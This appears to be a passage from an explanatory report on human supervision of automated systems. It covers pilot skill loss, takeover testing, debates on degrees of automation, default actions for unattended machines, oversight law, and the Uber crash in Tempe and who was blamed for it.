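| Failure | Said something was wrong | Cross-checked other instruments | Left the assigned path or neared a stall | Diagnosed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
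| Slow altimeter | 16 of 16 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Wrong heading indicator | 15 of 16 | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Nearly everyone noticed each failure. All but one pilot diagnosed the airspeed failure, which resembled the one on flight 447. Even so, only one avoided coming close enough to a stall to set off the warning. Half of the pilots set it off at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. They would have scored very well on a test that recorded only whether they eventually found the fault.

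The experiment did not measure the same pilots before they started using automation, so it cannot show how much skill they had lost. An older experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), described by Casner and colleagues, gives better evidence of loss over time. The researchers trained pilots until they were proficient, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well, but their ability to recall procedures and keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly. However, these pilots had stopped flying altogether, while airline pilots still watch the automation fly and can learn from what they see.

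How much pilots learn may depend on their attention. Roughly every two minutes, Casner and colleagues asked pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, 20% of the answers were about something other than the flight, compared with 7% when pilots flew without the autopilot or flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. This fits the idea that following the automation closely preserves skill. But the study had 16 pilots and did not experimentally control their attention, so the result could also mean that less skilled pilots are more easily distracted.

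Skill loss may affect medicine too. In a 2025 observational study, endoscopists (doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera) detected less without AI after they had begun using it routinely. The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so differences in their patients or workload could partly explain the decline. They may also have looked less carefully when the AI was off, rather than lost the ability to recognise what they saw. Asking doctors with and without routine AI use to search the same recordings unaided would help to separate these explanations. Showing that AI use caused the decline would require random assignment.

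### Running a takeover test

The tester first sets how long a person has to regain stable control, based on how quickly the failure would cause harm, and defines what counts as stable. For an aircraft, that might mean staying for a full minute within 300 feet of the assigned altitude and 10 knots of the assigned speed, the limits Casner and colleagues used to score their pilots. As in a detection test, the tester then inserts failures without warning while people do their usual work. If drivers will be allowed to use a phone on the road, they should have one in their hands during the test.

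The main result is the share of people who reach stable control within the time budget. Anyone who never responds counts as a failure. The driving studies left such people out of their averages, which removed the cases that matter most.

Testers should analyze each person's first takeover separately, because the second is about a second faster. If practice reduced the median in the earlier example from 2.5 seconds to 1.5, the share of takeovers longer than 5 seconds would fall from 8% to less than 1%. A company that tested the same few people repeatedly could therefore underestimate by a factor of ten how often a first takeover would exceed its time budget. A claim that 99% of first takeovers succeed requires 299 tests without a failure, the same number as a claim of 99% detection, and each test must use a different person.

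Some faults in the test should be unfamiliar. A tester can change the symptoms of a practised fault, for instance by adding a stream of irrelevant messages to a loss of airspeed. Another fault might disconnect only part of the automation, or make an alarm stop while the danger continues. The people who write the training exercises should not know which faults are in the test, and the tester should replace a fault once people start talking about it.

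A person's understanding of a situation is harder to measure than their actions. In one method, researchers stop the simulator and ask the person what is happening. Sarter and Woods object that people learn from the questions what is relevant, so they may recall things they would not have thought of on their own. Sarter and Woods are also wary of asking people to rate their own awareness, because someone who has misjudged the situation may not know it.

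They prefer to include events to which a person who understands the situation will respond differently from one who does not. When an aircraft loses airspeed, a pilot who thinks it is flying too fast will reduce thrust or raise the nose, while one who recognises an approaching stall will lower the nose. A correct action may be a lucky guess or a habit, so an interview afterwards can establish why the person acted as they did. The pilot who would have disconnected the autothrottle without knowing why would have passed a test that judged only actions.

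If the plan is for a more senior person to step in, the test should include that handover. When the captain of flight 447 returned, alarms were sounding in the cockpit and he had less than three minutes to work out what he had missed. The tester can bring in the senior person at a realistic moment, with only the displays and colleagues they would have in service, and measure how long they take to understand the situation.

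### What practice restores

The driving studies show that practice speeds up the first reaction. There is much less evidence that it restores the ability to diagnose an unfamiliar fault. In the 747 experiment, pilots who said their airline's refresher training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings did no better than the other pilots on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. The crew of flight 447 also had trouble diagnosing the fault when the symptoms did not match the exercise they had practiced.

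Casner and colleagues recommend some practice flying on basic instruments, without the flight director, and more frequent practice at navigation and diagnosis. They note good evidence that computer-based simulators can maintain these mental skills, which would make frequent practice cheaper. They also suggest that pilots follow the automation more actively, but question whether people can keep doing so when the system seldom fails. *Objective Evaluation of the Retention of Manual Control Skills* argues that training standards for manual flying need more research to have a sound scientific basis.

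A company can test its training by giving it to a randomly chosen half of its supervisors, then testing everyone on both the faults covered in the training and faults that neither half has practised. If the trained half does better only on the practised faults, the training has taught them to recognise those faults and little else. The company should repeat the test several months later with new faults, because the pilots in the 1971 experiment were proficient when their training ended but had lost much of their grasp of procedures four months later.

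## Deciding how much to automate and what happens when no one answers

If tests of detection, checking and takeover show that supervisors cannot do what a design expects of them, the design has to change. The best change depends on why they failed.

Giving each supervisor fewer machines shortens the queue of problems and leaves more time to understand each one. This helps supervisors who fail because they are busy. It does little for those who miss a silent fault after hours of calm, and it may leave them with even less to do.

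Hiring more supervisors also shortens queues, but an extra person does not always bring an independent view. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators* (Bye, 2020) describes research on shift technical advisors, who are meant to give a nuclear control-room crew independent advice. The advisors helped in some circumstances but did not improve crews' performance overall, perhaps because the shift supervisors gave them tasks and they became ordinary members of the team. One advisor seemed to have a better overview when watching the crew on video from another room.

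As automation becomes more capable, people handle fewer problems, but those problems are harder and people get less practice. Less automation keeps people involved. In the partial automation condition of *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human-machine system performance* (2014), the computer found and identified a target, and the person acting as pilot decided whether to fire. People made larger tracking errors with no automation than with partial or full automation, but they responded faster on a monitoring task under partial automation than under full.

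The kind of help also matters. In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley had 30 students eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of a screen, and tried ten ways of dividing the work between student and computer. Students missed the most boxes when they worked entirely by hand. They dealt with more boxes when the computer only helped carry out their choices than when it also helped work out a strategy.

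A designer can also let the division of work change with the supervisor's workload, or give the machine a safe state it can reach without help. But the choice between more and less automation comes first and depends on a question researchers still dispute.

### Whether more automation makes failures worse

Many researchers expect more automation to improve performance when the automation works and worsen performance when it fails. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of software that helps surgeons find their way inside a patient in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. More automation should make the surgeons faster and more accurate while the software works, but should also make its mistakes more harmful.

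The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. At a higher degree, the machine did more of a given stage of the work or also took on a later stage, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. For each experiment, the researchers calculated a rank correlation, from −1 to 1, between the degree of automation and each outcome.

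| Result | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The ranks recorded only whether differences were statistically significant, so the correlations show how consistently adding automation helped or harmed people, but not by how much. A designer weighing faster routine work against slower recovery from failures needs to know the size of both effects.

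Performance after a failure seemed to suffer most when the machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. The correlation for that step was −0.90, but it came from only two experiments by the same research group, so it gives limited support for leaving the choice to a person.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, argued that the meta-analysis provides little evidence about complex work, because only four of its 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. Among those four, more automation improved routine performance for airline pilots and had no effect on any measure for air traffic controllers. Of the four, only the controller study measured performance after a failure.

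Jamieson and Skraaning also doubted that designers can use a single scale of automation. They cited a US Federal Aviation Administration report on airlines that had adopted rigid definitions of levels of automation. Several dropped them after finding that pilots combine the autopilot, flight director and automatic thrust in ways that do not fit a simple hierarchy.

They then published their own experiment, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019). Licensed nuclear crews worked in a full-scale simulator, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. While they worked, a valve in the pressure relief system failed to close. Situation awareness rose with automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. The expected effects on workload and handling the failure did not appear.

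Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most important objection is that the valve failed while the procedure system kept working. Help that still works may well make a fault easier to manage, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the help disappears or gives wrong advice.

*The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), on Jamieson and Skraaning's side of the debate, argues in response that overly narrow definitions of failure limit what models of human performance can explain. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) gives the example of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which the automation followed its design but received unreliable input. Designers need to know about both this kind of failure and failures of the automation itself, but an experiment on a faulty valve cannot show how crews cope with automation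 that gives faulty advice.

Wickens and colleagues also criticised how the experiment measured situation awareness. Crews rated how important various readings were, but an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Their case needs this objection because a small sample could explain why the experiment missed a fall in awareness, but would not easily explain why it found a significant rise.

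The sample does weaken the other findings. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is larger than about 1.2 times the standard deviation of that difference across crews. Smaller effects that matter for safety could easily be missed. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine work and failures. The crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning discounted these reports because performance had not changed.

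In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and kept their conclusion. They are right that nobody has established the trade-off for professionals doing complex work, but their experiment does not rule it out. Accidents such as Air France 447 cannot show whether it exists either, because accident reports leave out the flights that automation saved.

Bye describes a study closer to the test Wickens and colleagues wanted, in which a computerised procedure system gave wrong information. Unlicensed operators at a training centre noticed when it wrongly showed that a condition had not been met, but not when it wrongly showed a green tick. In a follow-up at a nuclear plant's training simulator, the crew checked everything, as the plant's rules and training required. This suggests training can protect people from a faulty aid. However, the study did not compare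 degrees of automation, and Bye asks how so much checking affects workload.

The evidence on either side is even harder to apply to chatbots and other generative AI. Pak (2026), in *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale*, notes that researchers established effects such as this one only with trained operators in bounded tasks. Whether those effects hold for nearly a billion mostly untrained users is an open question.

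### A study that could settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would have licensed crews do realistic work, and would compare a system that only analyses the situation with one that also recommends or takes the action. It would measure performance both in routine work and after a failure. Some crews would face a failed valve and others a failed automated aid. The researchers would ask crews about the actual state of the plant just before the failure, and the main result would come from each crew's first failure.

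Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose 80% of crews recover when an aid that only analyses information fails, and 60% recover when the failed aid also chooses the action. Researchers would need about 80 crews in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. An experiment that measured recovery time instead would need fewer crews, and several laboratories could pool their results.

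Skraaning describes plans to test operators individually in a compact reactor simulator. The tests would use failures in which two automatic systems work against each other or the automation hides a fault. Testing individuals makes larger samples practical, but the results may not apply to crews. In one study that Bye describes, crews with better teamwork diagnosed complex accidents faster, but teamwork made almost no difference in standard accidents.

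Until someone runs that experiment, designers should treat the trade-off as a risk to test for in their own systems. They may also be able to reduce it. According to NASA slides, transparency, meaning a display that supports the operator's situation awareness, can improve the response to failures without giving up the benefits of automation.

Another possibility is to back up a high degree of automation with a lower one. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) studied people who looked for potential conflicts between aircraft in simulated air traffic control. It concludes that simple highlighting of aircraft could help alongside more advanced automation if the highlighting keeps working when the advanced automation fails. If both fail, people may do worse, because they rely on the highlighting to direct their attention. A backup that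 uses the same radar data as the main system could fail along with it.

### Automation that adapts to workload

Adaptive automation changes the division of work during operation, for example by taking over a task when the supervisor is busy and handing it back when things are quiet. Johnson, in *Teaming with Technology*, combined experiments from 2000 to 2025 and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance and safety. People's trust in it was healthier when the changes responded to events or the person's state.

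Designers have to choose what triggers a change in the level of automation. Suppose replanning drones' routes takes 25% of a supervisor's time, and the automation takes over this task whenever utilisation rises above 70%. If utilisation reaches 75%, the takeover lowers it to 50%. If the automation hands the task back below 70%, utilisation returns to 75% and the cycle repeats. Taking over above 80% and handing back below 50% avoids this, because the gap between the thresholds is larger than the share of time the task takes.

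Utilisation is also an unreliable trigger, because supervisors can look idle when they have missed a problem. A trigger based on an event, such as a storm warning or a sudden rise in requests, is easier to test and easier for the supervisor to predict.

The greatest danger is that the division of work changes at the busiest moment, when the supervisor is least able to keep track of it. A pilot who has lost track of an autopilot's mode has the same problem. The automation should therefore take over whole tasks rather than parts of them, and hand a task back only when the supervisor accepts it. If nobody accepts it, the automation has to be able to continue the task.

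### When removing the supervisor reduces harm

The strongest argument for removing supervisors altogether is that they also make mistakes. Suppose a machine makes a million decisions, of which 98 contain minor errors and 2 contain severe ones, each as harmful as 1,000 minor errors. A supervisor corrects 59 of the minor errors and one of the severe ones, but also changes 100 correct decisions to wrong ones.

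| | Minor errors | Severe errors | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 98 | 2 | 2,098 |
| Supervisor whose own errors are all minor | 139 | 1 | 1,139 |
| Supervisor who makes one severe error | 138 | 2 | 2,138 |

Removing the supervisor reduces errors from 140 to 100 in both cases, but it nearly doubles the harm in one and slightly reduces it in the other. A company that only counts errors could therefore remove a valuable safeguard. It also needs to know how often supervisors catch severe failures and how often they cause them. Both events are rare enough to require deliberate testing.

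Removing the human operator is most likely to reduce harm when engineers can define the danger in advance, the machine can detect it reliably, and a person would respond too slowly. The automatic safeguards in a nuclear plant meet these conditions. Removing the operator is riskiest when failures are unforeseen, because the machine has no prepared response and no one is there to devise one. For example, a controller that keeps a tank full may make fewer errors than any operator for years, then empty the supply by refilling the tank after it starts to leak.

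Identical machines add to this risk. Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, a paper about their company's own system, cite research on nuclear plants that identifies software faults shared by every identical copy as the main concern. A supervisor's mistake usually affects a few machines, while a shared fault can affect the whole fleet at once. A company can remove people from individual decisions and still keep someone who watches the whole fleet and has the authority to stop it.

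Another safeguard is a simpler controller that engineers can verify thoroughly. Grosvenor and colleagues describe the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller runs the machine until it nears its safe operating limits, and a separate module then switches control to the verified one. The machine can then recover without a person, but only from dangers that the limits cover. The safeguard also fails if both controllers depend on the same faulty sensor.

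### Stopping, continuing or leaving

A machine needs a default action for when it has no supervisor or its supervisor does not answer in time. For a vehicle, the default is usually a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as a stop. But whether stopping is safe depends on where the vehicle is. A car can stop safely in a parking bay but not on a railway crossing, and during the San Francisco blackout, stopped cars blocked other traffic.

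A designer can choose a default by comparing the risk of reaching each state with the risk of waiting there. Suppose a car on a motorway has a problem it cannot resolve. Each minute stopped in a traffic lane carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a crash, compared with 1 in 20,000 on the shoulder. Driving slowly to the shoulder carries a 1 in 1,000 chance if the sensors work and 1 in 100 if they are damaged. The table shows the approximate number of crashes in 1,000 such incidents.

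| Default | Help after 1 minute | Help after 5 minutes | Help after 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 1 | 5 | 30 |
| Drive to the shoulder, sensors working | 1 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Drive to the shoulder, sensors damaged | 10 | 10.3 | 11.5 |

With working sensors, the two defaults are about equally safe if help comes within a minute, but stopping in the lane is 12 times as dangerous if help takes half an hour. A company that chose its default based on ordinary waits would have the wrong one during a surge. With damaged sensors, stopping in the lane is safer unless the wait is long. The default therefore has to depend on both what is wrong with the machine and how long it is likely to wait.

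Continuing cautiously makes sense when the machine can still do its main task and stopping would create a new danger. A car with a broken rear camera, for example, might finish crossing a junction slowly before it parks. Leaving the area is better when the place itself is dangerous, as in a fire or flood, and the machine can still travel safely. Stopping immediately is best when the machine's perception or control has become unreliable, because any further movement could hurt someone.

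Some machines cannot safely stop, and others need further action after they stop. A reactor that has shut down still produces heat and needs cooling. A pump that stops delivering a heart drug may harm the patient. A software agent that stops halfway through moving records may leave some duplicated and others missing, so it should either finish the step or restore the last consistent copy.

The machine also has to act while it still has a choice. If a drone has 12 minutes of battery left, needs 8 minutes to fly home and must land with 2 minutes in reserve, it can wait 2 minutes for an answer. After that, it can't get home with its reserve intact and may have to land wherever it is. The designer should base the time limit on this deadline rather than on how long a supervisor usually takes to answer.

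A tester can check the default action by cutting off the supervisor's connection at the worst points of a journey, with one sensor or motor also disabled. The default should work without the network, and the machine should have a second option if the first is blocked. Repeating the test with many machines at once will show whether they all head for the same parking space.

### What the law requires

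Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants or helps run a power grid, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, override it, and stop it in a safe state. For some uses of remote biometric identification, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

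The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. Article 14 does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own safety legislation.

Article 14 covers many of the right problems, but it does not specify how many failures a supervisor has to catch or how quickly. A company could give its staff a stop button and a course on automation bias without measuring whether they use the button in time.

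US rules for small drones (Part 107) instead limit each pilot to one drone at a time unless the Federal Aviation Administration grants a waiver. This ratio is easy to enforce, but it applies equally to a drone flown by hand and one that delivers parcels by itself. The agency can consider that difference when it reviews a waiver request. In August 2025, it proposed rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight that would rely more on automation and replace the traditional pilot with operations supervisors and flight coordinators.

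Remote assistance for driverless cars has fewer detailed rules. In his letter to the US road-safety agency, Markey (2026) wrote that companies' policies and the qualifications of their remote staff vary widely, though he accepted that remote assistance is not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup. A 2024 California law addresses one consequence of failed assistance by letting emergency officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving requires a human "technical supervisor" who can deactivate a vehicle remotely or approve a manoeuvre it proposes. The vehicle must still be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

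The German approach improves on a rule that only requires a person because it also covers what happens when that person does not respond. None of these rules sets a minimum score for supervisors. A regulator could require companies to report the share of silent failures that supervisors detect in unannounced tests and the longest time a machine waits for help in a simulated surge. Those results would be harder to compare across industries than a ratio, but they would measure whether the supervision works.

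### Green's objection to mandatory oversight

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, has argued that laws requiring human oversight can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he compared 41 policies with research on how people use algorithms and found that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect of them. The policies therefore give false reassurance, help to legitimise flawed systems, and let agencies and developers shift the blame to the person who was supposed to catch the error.

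Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts a system, that using an algorithm is appropriate at all and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight. The public could then review the plan and reject it.

Defenders of oversight can reply that poor supervision is often a fixable design problem. The crew in Bye's follow-up checked a faulty procedure system thoroughly because their plant had trained them to. A legal duty to supervise can also give supervisors the time and authority to overrule a machine, and give people harmed by a decision someone to appeal to. If lawmakers dropped the duty and changed nothing else, agencies might use the same flawed systems without supervision.

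This reply is convincing only where someone has shown that the supervisors can do the job. Some tasks are impossible, such as judging a decision in seconds without independent information. Green's evidence comes from government decisions about people, such as whether to release a defendant before trial, so it does not show how well supervisors of drones or power plants perform. But his demand for evidence before deployment applies equally to them. If supervisors fail the tests and better design does not help, the company should not be able to cite them as a safeguard. It would have to show that the machine is safe without them or keep it out of service.

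## Deciding what caused an error after an incident

After an accident, a company may cite its supervisor's error as the explanation. "Human error" means that someone's planned actions did not achieve what they wanted. The label can be accurate, but it rarely explains why the actions failed. If a control-room operator closes the wrong valve, the label applies whether two valves looked identical, she had been at work for 14 hours, or she was watching a film. Each case needs a different remedy, and an investigator who stops at "human error" has no way to choose between them.

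### What accident statistics count

People often claim that human error causes 70% to 90% of accidents. For roads, the usual figure is 94%, from *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015), a fact sheet by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In a survey from 2005 to 2007, researchers investigated a sample of 5,470 crashes and recorded the "critical reason" for each, meaning the last event in the chain of causes. NHTSA assigned this reason to the driver in 94% of crashes, to a fault in the vehicle in about 2%, and to surroundings such as a slick road in another 2%.

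Recording the last event suited the survey's purpose, because NHTSA wanted to know what happened just before crashes to help engineers develop technology that avoids them. But this method leaves out earlier causes. If a driver brakes too late on an icy, unlit road, the researcher may record only the late braking, although grit or a street lamp might also have prevented the crash.

Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) quotes NHTSA's warning that the critical reason is not the cause of the crash or an assignment of fault. Officials have often ignored this distinction. Elaine Chao, then transportation secretary, cited the 94% figure on television in January 2018. In testimony to the Senate, the NTSB linked the large majority of road deaths directly to human error, then discussed the lives that automation might save.

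The 94% figure can't show how many lives that would be. NHTSA classified 41% of the drivers' errors as failures of recognition and 33% as bad decisions, and an automated car also has to recognise hazards and decide what to do. The survey also counted only crashes that happened, so it left out those that drivers had prevented.

Suppose drivers meet a million dangerous situations and crash in 100 of them, with 94 of the crashes coded as driver error. A machine that avoids all 94 but fails in one of every 5,000 situations that drivers handled safely would cause about 200 new crashes. The total would roughly double, even though the machine had prevented every crash coded as driver error.

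Such figures are even less informative about supervised automation, because the supervisor is there to catch the machine's mistakes. Suppose a machine makes 100 dangerous mistakes a year and its supervisors catch 90. The last event before each of the 10 accidents is a supervisor's miss, so all 10 are attributed to human error. If a bad software update then doubles the machine's mistakes and supervisors still catch 90% of them, there will be 20 accidents, all still attributed to human error even though only the machine got worse.

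To find out what removing the person would achieve, researchers have to compare accident rates with and without the person in similar conditions. They also need a rule for deciding which accidents involved automation. Espeland (2026), in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)*, counted crashes in which the automated system was engaged at any point in the 30 seconds before the crash. The rule matters because people often grab the controls at the last moment. In the 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, the safety driver took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, which switched the automation off. Under a rule based on who was in control at impact, this would have counted as a human driver's crash.

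### Questions for an investigator

An investigator can work outwards from the person to the machine and then to the company:

1. Did the person have the information, the time and the practice to prevent the harm? The time should run from when a person could first have noticed the problem, which may be later than when the machine detected it.
2. How many other demands were there? Some come from the job, and some the person may have added.
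3. What could the automation not handle?
4. What did it signal, and did the signal come early enough to be useful?
5. Who set the staffing and the machine's default action, and what did they know when they did so?

Investigators should ask all five questions, even if the first answer seems to settle the matter. An investigator who stops after finding that the supervisor was inattentive will miss the decisions that made one person's attention so important, while one who starts with the company may never establish whether the supervisor could have prevented the harm.

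### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo that Uber had equipped with its own automated driving system hit and killed her at 39 mph. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was alone in the car, which had been driving itself for 19 minutes. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data and cameras.

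Vasquez had enough practice. She had completed Uber's training, which prepared drivers for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and had travelled the route 73 times with the automation on. She also had the information she needed, because the road was lit and nothing blocked her view.

The time the operator had to respond is harder to determine. The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the car was still on a bend, where drivers usually watch their own lane. An attentive driver might not have noticed her until the road straightened 3.9 seconds before impact. The NTSB concluded that such a driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and begin to respond.

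The lower figure is somewhat cautious. It appears to come from subtracting the 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop from the time before impact, but a braking car covers less ground than one that keeps its speed. The car left the bend about 74 metres from Herzberg and could stop in about 22, so a driver had about 2.6 seconds to start braking. A driver who took 2.72 seconds, the average in the takeover experiments, and then braked as hard as possible would have hit her at about 15 mph.

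Vasquez's job was to watch the road and the automation, keep her hands and foot over the controls, and record unusual events on a tablet. She didn't need to use the tablet at the time. But her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, including from about 6 seconds before impact until 1 second before.

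The automation could not work out what Herzberg was or where she was going.

| Seconds before impact | Software's classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
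| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's previous positions. It then treated the object as stationary or predicted that it would move in the usual way for its type, such as along its lane for a vehicle. The sensors tracked Herzberg all the way across the road, but the software never combined her positions into a path. It also wasn't programmed to allow by default for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. It could have predicted such a crossing from her movements only if it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

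The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, because engineers worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The wait was also meant to give the driver time to take over, but no alarm sounded until 0.2 seconds before impact.

Even then, the software only planned to slow down gradually. It could brake hard only if braking within its limit of 7 metres per second squared would avoid the collision completely. When the emergency began, the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg, and stopping in that distance required deceleration of about 8.4 metres per second squared, which was above the software's limit. The car could brake at about 9 on that road. If it had done so, it might still have hit her, because brakes take a moment to reach full force, but at a much lower speed.

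Uber had also set Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize one command over another if they conflicted.

In autumn 2017, Uber reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. The company reasoned that the tablet made it easier to record events, and the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as Cruise, used two people per car. Uber had cameras facing its drivers but seldom reviewed the recordings. Even so, it caught 18 drivers using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and dismissed nine of them. It had no safety division, and the head of operations was also the safety manager.

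Uber's managers therefore knew that some drivers used their phones and that pedestrians crossed outside crosswalks. They still relied on one driver as the main protection against an emergency.

### One probable cause and several ways to prevent the crash

The NTSB decided that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone had distracted her. Its list of contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of drivers and lack of adequate measures against complacency. It also included Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

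Several changes might have prevented the crash or made it less severe:

| Change | Likely effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An attentive driver | Crash avoided or less severe | Braking tests and an analysis of what the driver could see |
| Volvo's emergency braking left on | Crash avoided in 17 of 20 simulated variations, and impact below 10 mph in the other three | Volvo's simulation, which assumed ideal sensors, and an independent track test |
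| Uber's software from September 2018 | Braking more than 4 seconds before the original impact | Uber's own simulation |
| A second person in the car | Another chance to notice Herzberg, and a reminder to the driver to watch the road | Nobody tested this |

The companies that ran the two simulations had a stake in the results, but they agree with the failures recorded in the car's own data. If any one of several changes could have prevented the crash, there is no sensible way to say what percentage of it the driver caused. A survey that recorded only the last event would probably have classified the crash as a recognition error by the driver.

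The NTSB's choice of Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause also fits poorly with its finding that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures. The NTSB's recommendations are more useful than its ranking of causes. It addressed all six to organisations: Uber, the state of Arizona, NHTSA and an association of motor-vehicle administrators. In one, it asked NHTSA to check whether companies' test plans include adequate monitoring of drivers' attention.

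### Who takes the blame

The criminal case concerned only Vasquez. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide on 15 September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, which adds that Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that prosecutors had declined to charge the company. In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

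Her lawyers said instead that she had been looking at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If so, the distraction came partly from her employer, but she was still looking away from the road. Her lawyer also argued that with only one person in the car, a crash had been a matter of time. The prosecutor replied that she had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road.

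The outcome resembles a pattern that Madeleine Elish, a researcher at Data & Society, describes in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which opens with the Tempe crash. She argues that people may blame an operator who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a collision. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and of the people who designed and managed it.

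One of Elish's main examples is Three Mile Island. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". An Associated Press story made a similar claim two months later and mentioned only at the end that the plant's design made it hard to control. Elish points to managers' earlier decisions to keep the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. She accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but objects to treating those actions in isolation.

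A remote agent told a Waymo car in Austin that a school bus did not have active signals. Two days after the NTSB's preliminary report on the incident, School Bus Fleet published *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). But the NTSB had not assigned a cause and stated that it was still determining one, which the article includes further down.

The headline is a reasonable description of one step in the incident, since the agent's answer was wrong, but it is premature as an explanation. School Bus Fleet also reports that Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses in Austin more than 20 times that school year. One agent's mistake cannot explain that pattern, and investigators would need to know how many of the cars had asked an agent.

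Elish's argument is persuasive about who tends to be blamed, but it depends on the operator having had little control. The Three Mile Island operators had no instrument showing the water level in the core, whereas Vasquez had much more control and could have taken over at any time by braking or steering.

Her conduct supports the case for individual responsibility. Uber prohibited phones, and she had learnt the rule in training. According to the NTSB, she put her phone in the centre console about 15 minutes before the drive, and the show began streaming shortly before the car reached a public road. Research on vigilance explains why people who are trying to watch can still miss a rare event, but it doesn't excuse starting a television show before the watch begins. She also told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradict this.

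Holding people responsible for choices like these serves a practical purpose, because a phone ban achieves little if drivers expect no consequences. But Uber had already dismissed nine drivers for using phones, and that did not stop Vasquez. Since the crash, Uber has used cameras that sound a chime when a driver looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. The cameras make detection much more likely, and the chime can interrupt the distraction before it causes harm.

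Vasquez was responsible for choosing to look away, but Uber was still responsible for a system that depended so heavily on one person watching the road. A driver's conviction does not establish that the company's design was adequate.

### How hindsight distorts these judgements

People who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This tendency, called hindsight bias, affects judgements of both the driver and the company.

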